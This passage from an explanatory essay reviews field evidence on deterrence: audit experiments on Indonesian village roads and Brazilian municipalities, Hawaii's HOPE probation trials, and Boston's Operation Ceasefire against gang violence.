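Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The missing money was the difference between the road's estimated cost and the spending in the village's own accounts. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much material normally disappears when nobody steals any.

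In villages that were not promised an audit, 27.7 per cent of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages that were. The reduction is about eight percentage points across statistical models, though in one of them the estimate for the road alone is smaller and could be due to chance. Villages that auditors had visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for their audit, so the reduction came from the threat of an audit rather than from corrections by the auditors.

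Almost a fifth of the money went missing even when an audit was certain, because an audit was far from certain to lead to punishment. The auditors found fault in 90 per cent of the villages, but mostly with the paperwork. Missing receipts look suspicious but don't prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The main sanction was that auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, which may matter to a village head who wants to keep the job. Where an election was due within two years, the estimates imply that the audits cut missing spending to about 6 per cent.

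Project officials also adjusted in a way the auditors did not check, with more of their relatives getting jobs on the roads in audited villages. Olken takes this as suggestive evidence that one form of corruption had partly replaced another, although the relatives may have been better or more reliable workers.

One village's theft did not change another village's risk of an audit, so the trial tests deterrence in each village separately. An official who saw auditors next door might expect a visit too, so Olken assigned the promise of an audit to all or none of the study villages in each subdistrict. Among villages without the promise, distance to the nearest audited village made no difference to the money missing. The trial compared only audit probabilities of 4 and 100 per cent, so it cannot show where between them theft starts to fall.

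### Brazil's audits by public lottery

From 2003, Brazil's federal audit office chose municipalities across the country for audit by lottery, at public events held together with the national lottery. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities by February 2015. In each audit, 10 to 15 auditors took one or two weeks to examine how the municipality had spent federal money. The office published the reports and sent them to prosecutors, courts and the federal police, who decided on any punishment.

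The government had committed to a fair draw but not to a fixed number of draws, and it held between one and seven a year, depending on the budget. A mayor could work out the odds in a single lottery, which averaged 1.3 per cent, but could only guess the odds over a four-year term. Those ranged from about 9 per cent in the state of Minas Gerais to 26 per cent in Rio de Janeiro.

This uncertainty explains the study's main finding, that auditors found about 8 per cent less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those facing their first audit. If mayors had known the true odds, a past audit would not have changed their estimate of the risk of another, and it could have reduced corruption only by leading voters to replace corrupt mayors. Avis and colleagues conclude that mayors revise their estimate of the risk from their own and others' experience. Where local media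 could spread the news, having one more audited neighbour reduced a municipality's corruption by 7.5 per cent.

A past audit also made later legal action 20 per cent more likely. In the model Avis and colleagues fitted to the data, fear of such consequences accounts for 72 per cent of the fall in corruption, and elections account for much less. The same model predicts that a 10 per cent increase in the audit probability would reduce corruption by 14.6 per cent among mayors in their first term and by 9.3 per cent among those in their second and final term.

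The mayors in these audits had to guess the probability of being audited. The closest field test of an announced probability came in May 2009, when the audit office told 120 municipalities that it would draw 30 of them for an audit a year later. According to Avis and colleagues' summary of the evaluation by Zamboni and Litschig, the announcement raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchases that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent. The number drawn did not depend on what the mayors did, so here too each mayor faced a separate decision.

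The effects do not extend to everyone in a town hall. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied municipal officials after the same audits and found a short-run improvement only in managerial practices. It lasted four years and appeared only in highly corrupt municipalities. They call this limited effect surprising because the audits remove corrupt politicians and the law also allows severe sanctions against corrupt officials.

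### Short, certain jail terms for probationers

In Java inspection was certain but punishment was not. A court in Hawaii tried the opposite, with random inspections and a mild punishment after every violation. Under ordinary probation in Honolulu, where offenders live outside prison under a court's supervision, officers often let many failed drug tests and missed appointments pass before asking a judge to impose a long prison sentence. In 2004 the judge Steven Alm began a programme called Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE). He told probationers in open court that every violation would immediately bring a short stay in jail, usually a few days. They had to phone a hotline each weekday morning to learn whether they had a drug test that day. The judge, the police and the probation officers agreed beforehand on how to act on each violation, which left little room for the second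 thoughts that Schelling warned about.

Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported a randomised trial of HOPE with 493 probationers in 2009. After a year, 21 per cent of those in HOPE had a new arrest, compared with 47 per cent of those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group failed 13 per cent of their drug tests, compared with 46 per cent for the other group. They also spent about half as many days in prison, since the threat of a few days in jail prevented many longer sentences.

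The US government then paid for a larger trial, with about 1,500 probationers in four counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported in 2016 that new arrests were about as common in the programme as under ordinary probation. Poor execution does not easily explain the difference from Honolulu's results, because the evaluators judged that the counties had mostly run the programme as designed. Ordinary probation in Honolulu may have been unusually lax, so that HOPE raised the risk of punishment more there than it could elsewhere. Alm's personal authority may also have mattered. Neither trial can separate these explanations, because each compared two complete systems of supervision.

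HOPE started with 34 probationers and had more than 1,500 within five years, and its growth depended on how many of them complied. Kleiman argued that an authority should begin with a group small enough to punish reliably and expand as compliance frees its capacity. The weekly list in Lima follows the same principle. Neither of the two trials tested this argument, since both measured the behaviour of individuals assigned to a programme whose threats were already credible.

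### Boston's warning to its gangs

Operation Ceasefire in Boston relied more than any of these programmes on players' influence on one another. Chassang and colleagues cite it as a well-documented use of divide and conquer, because it publicly gives priority to homicides in the order in which they occur. In the mid-1990s a small number of gangs accounted for much of the killing among the city's young people. In 1996 police, prosecutors, probation officers and social workers began calling gang members to meetings and telling them that if anyone in a gang killed, the agencies would together pursue the whole gang by every legal means, from drug charges to outstanding warrants. They also offered help to people who wanted to leave.

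The agencies could not have cracked down on every gang at once. By promising to go after whichever gang killed first, they gave each gang a reason not to be first, much like a principal who commits to punishing the first person to join a protest. Because the whole gang would suffer for one member's shooting, members had a reason to restrain each other. A gang that held back also had less to fear from its rivals, who had heard the same warning. In August 1996, federal and local officers carried out the threat by arresting many members of a gang that had ignored it, and the agencies used the case as an example in later meetings.

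Anthony Braga and colleagues reported in 2001 that killings of people under 25 in Boston had fallen 63 per cent, from about 3.5 a month to 1.3, and that other large cities had no similarly abrupt change at the time. But youth homicide was falling across the United States, and monthly counts this small can vary widely by chance. In 2005 Richard Rosenfeld and colleagues compared Boston with other large American cities, allowing for differences between them, and found that Boston's decline was steeper than average, but not by enough to rule out chance. The 2001 study also could not separate the effect of the announced priority from the effects of everything else that began at about the same time, including the offers of help and a campaign against gun trafficking.

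In a randomised trial within one city, the programme would also affect the gangs in the control group. Gangs talk about what the police are doing, so a warning to half of them would soon reach the rest, and a gang's restraint would change how safe its rivals felt, whether or not those rivals had been to a meeting. Evaluations in other cities have therefore mostly compared warned gangs, or whole cities, with similar ones that received no warning.
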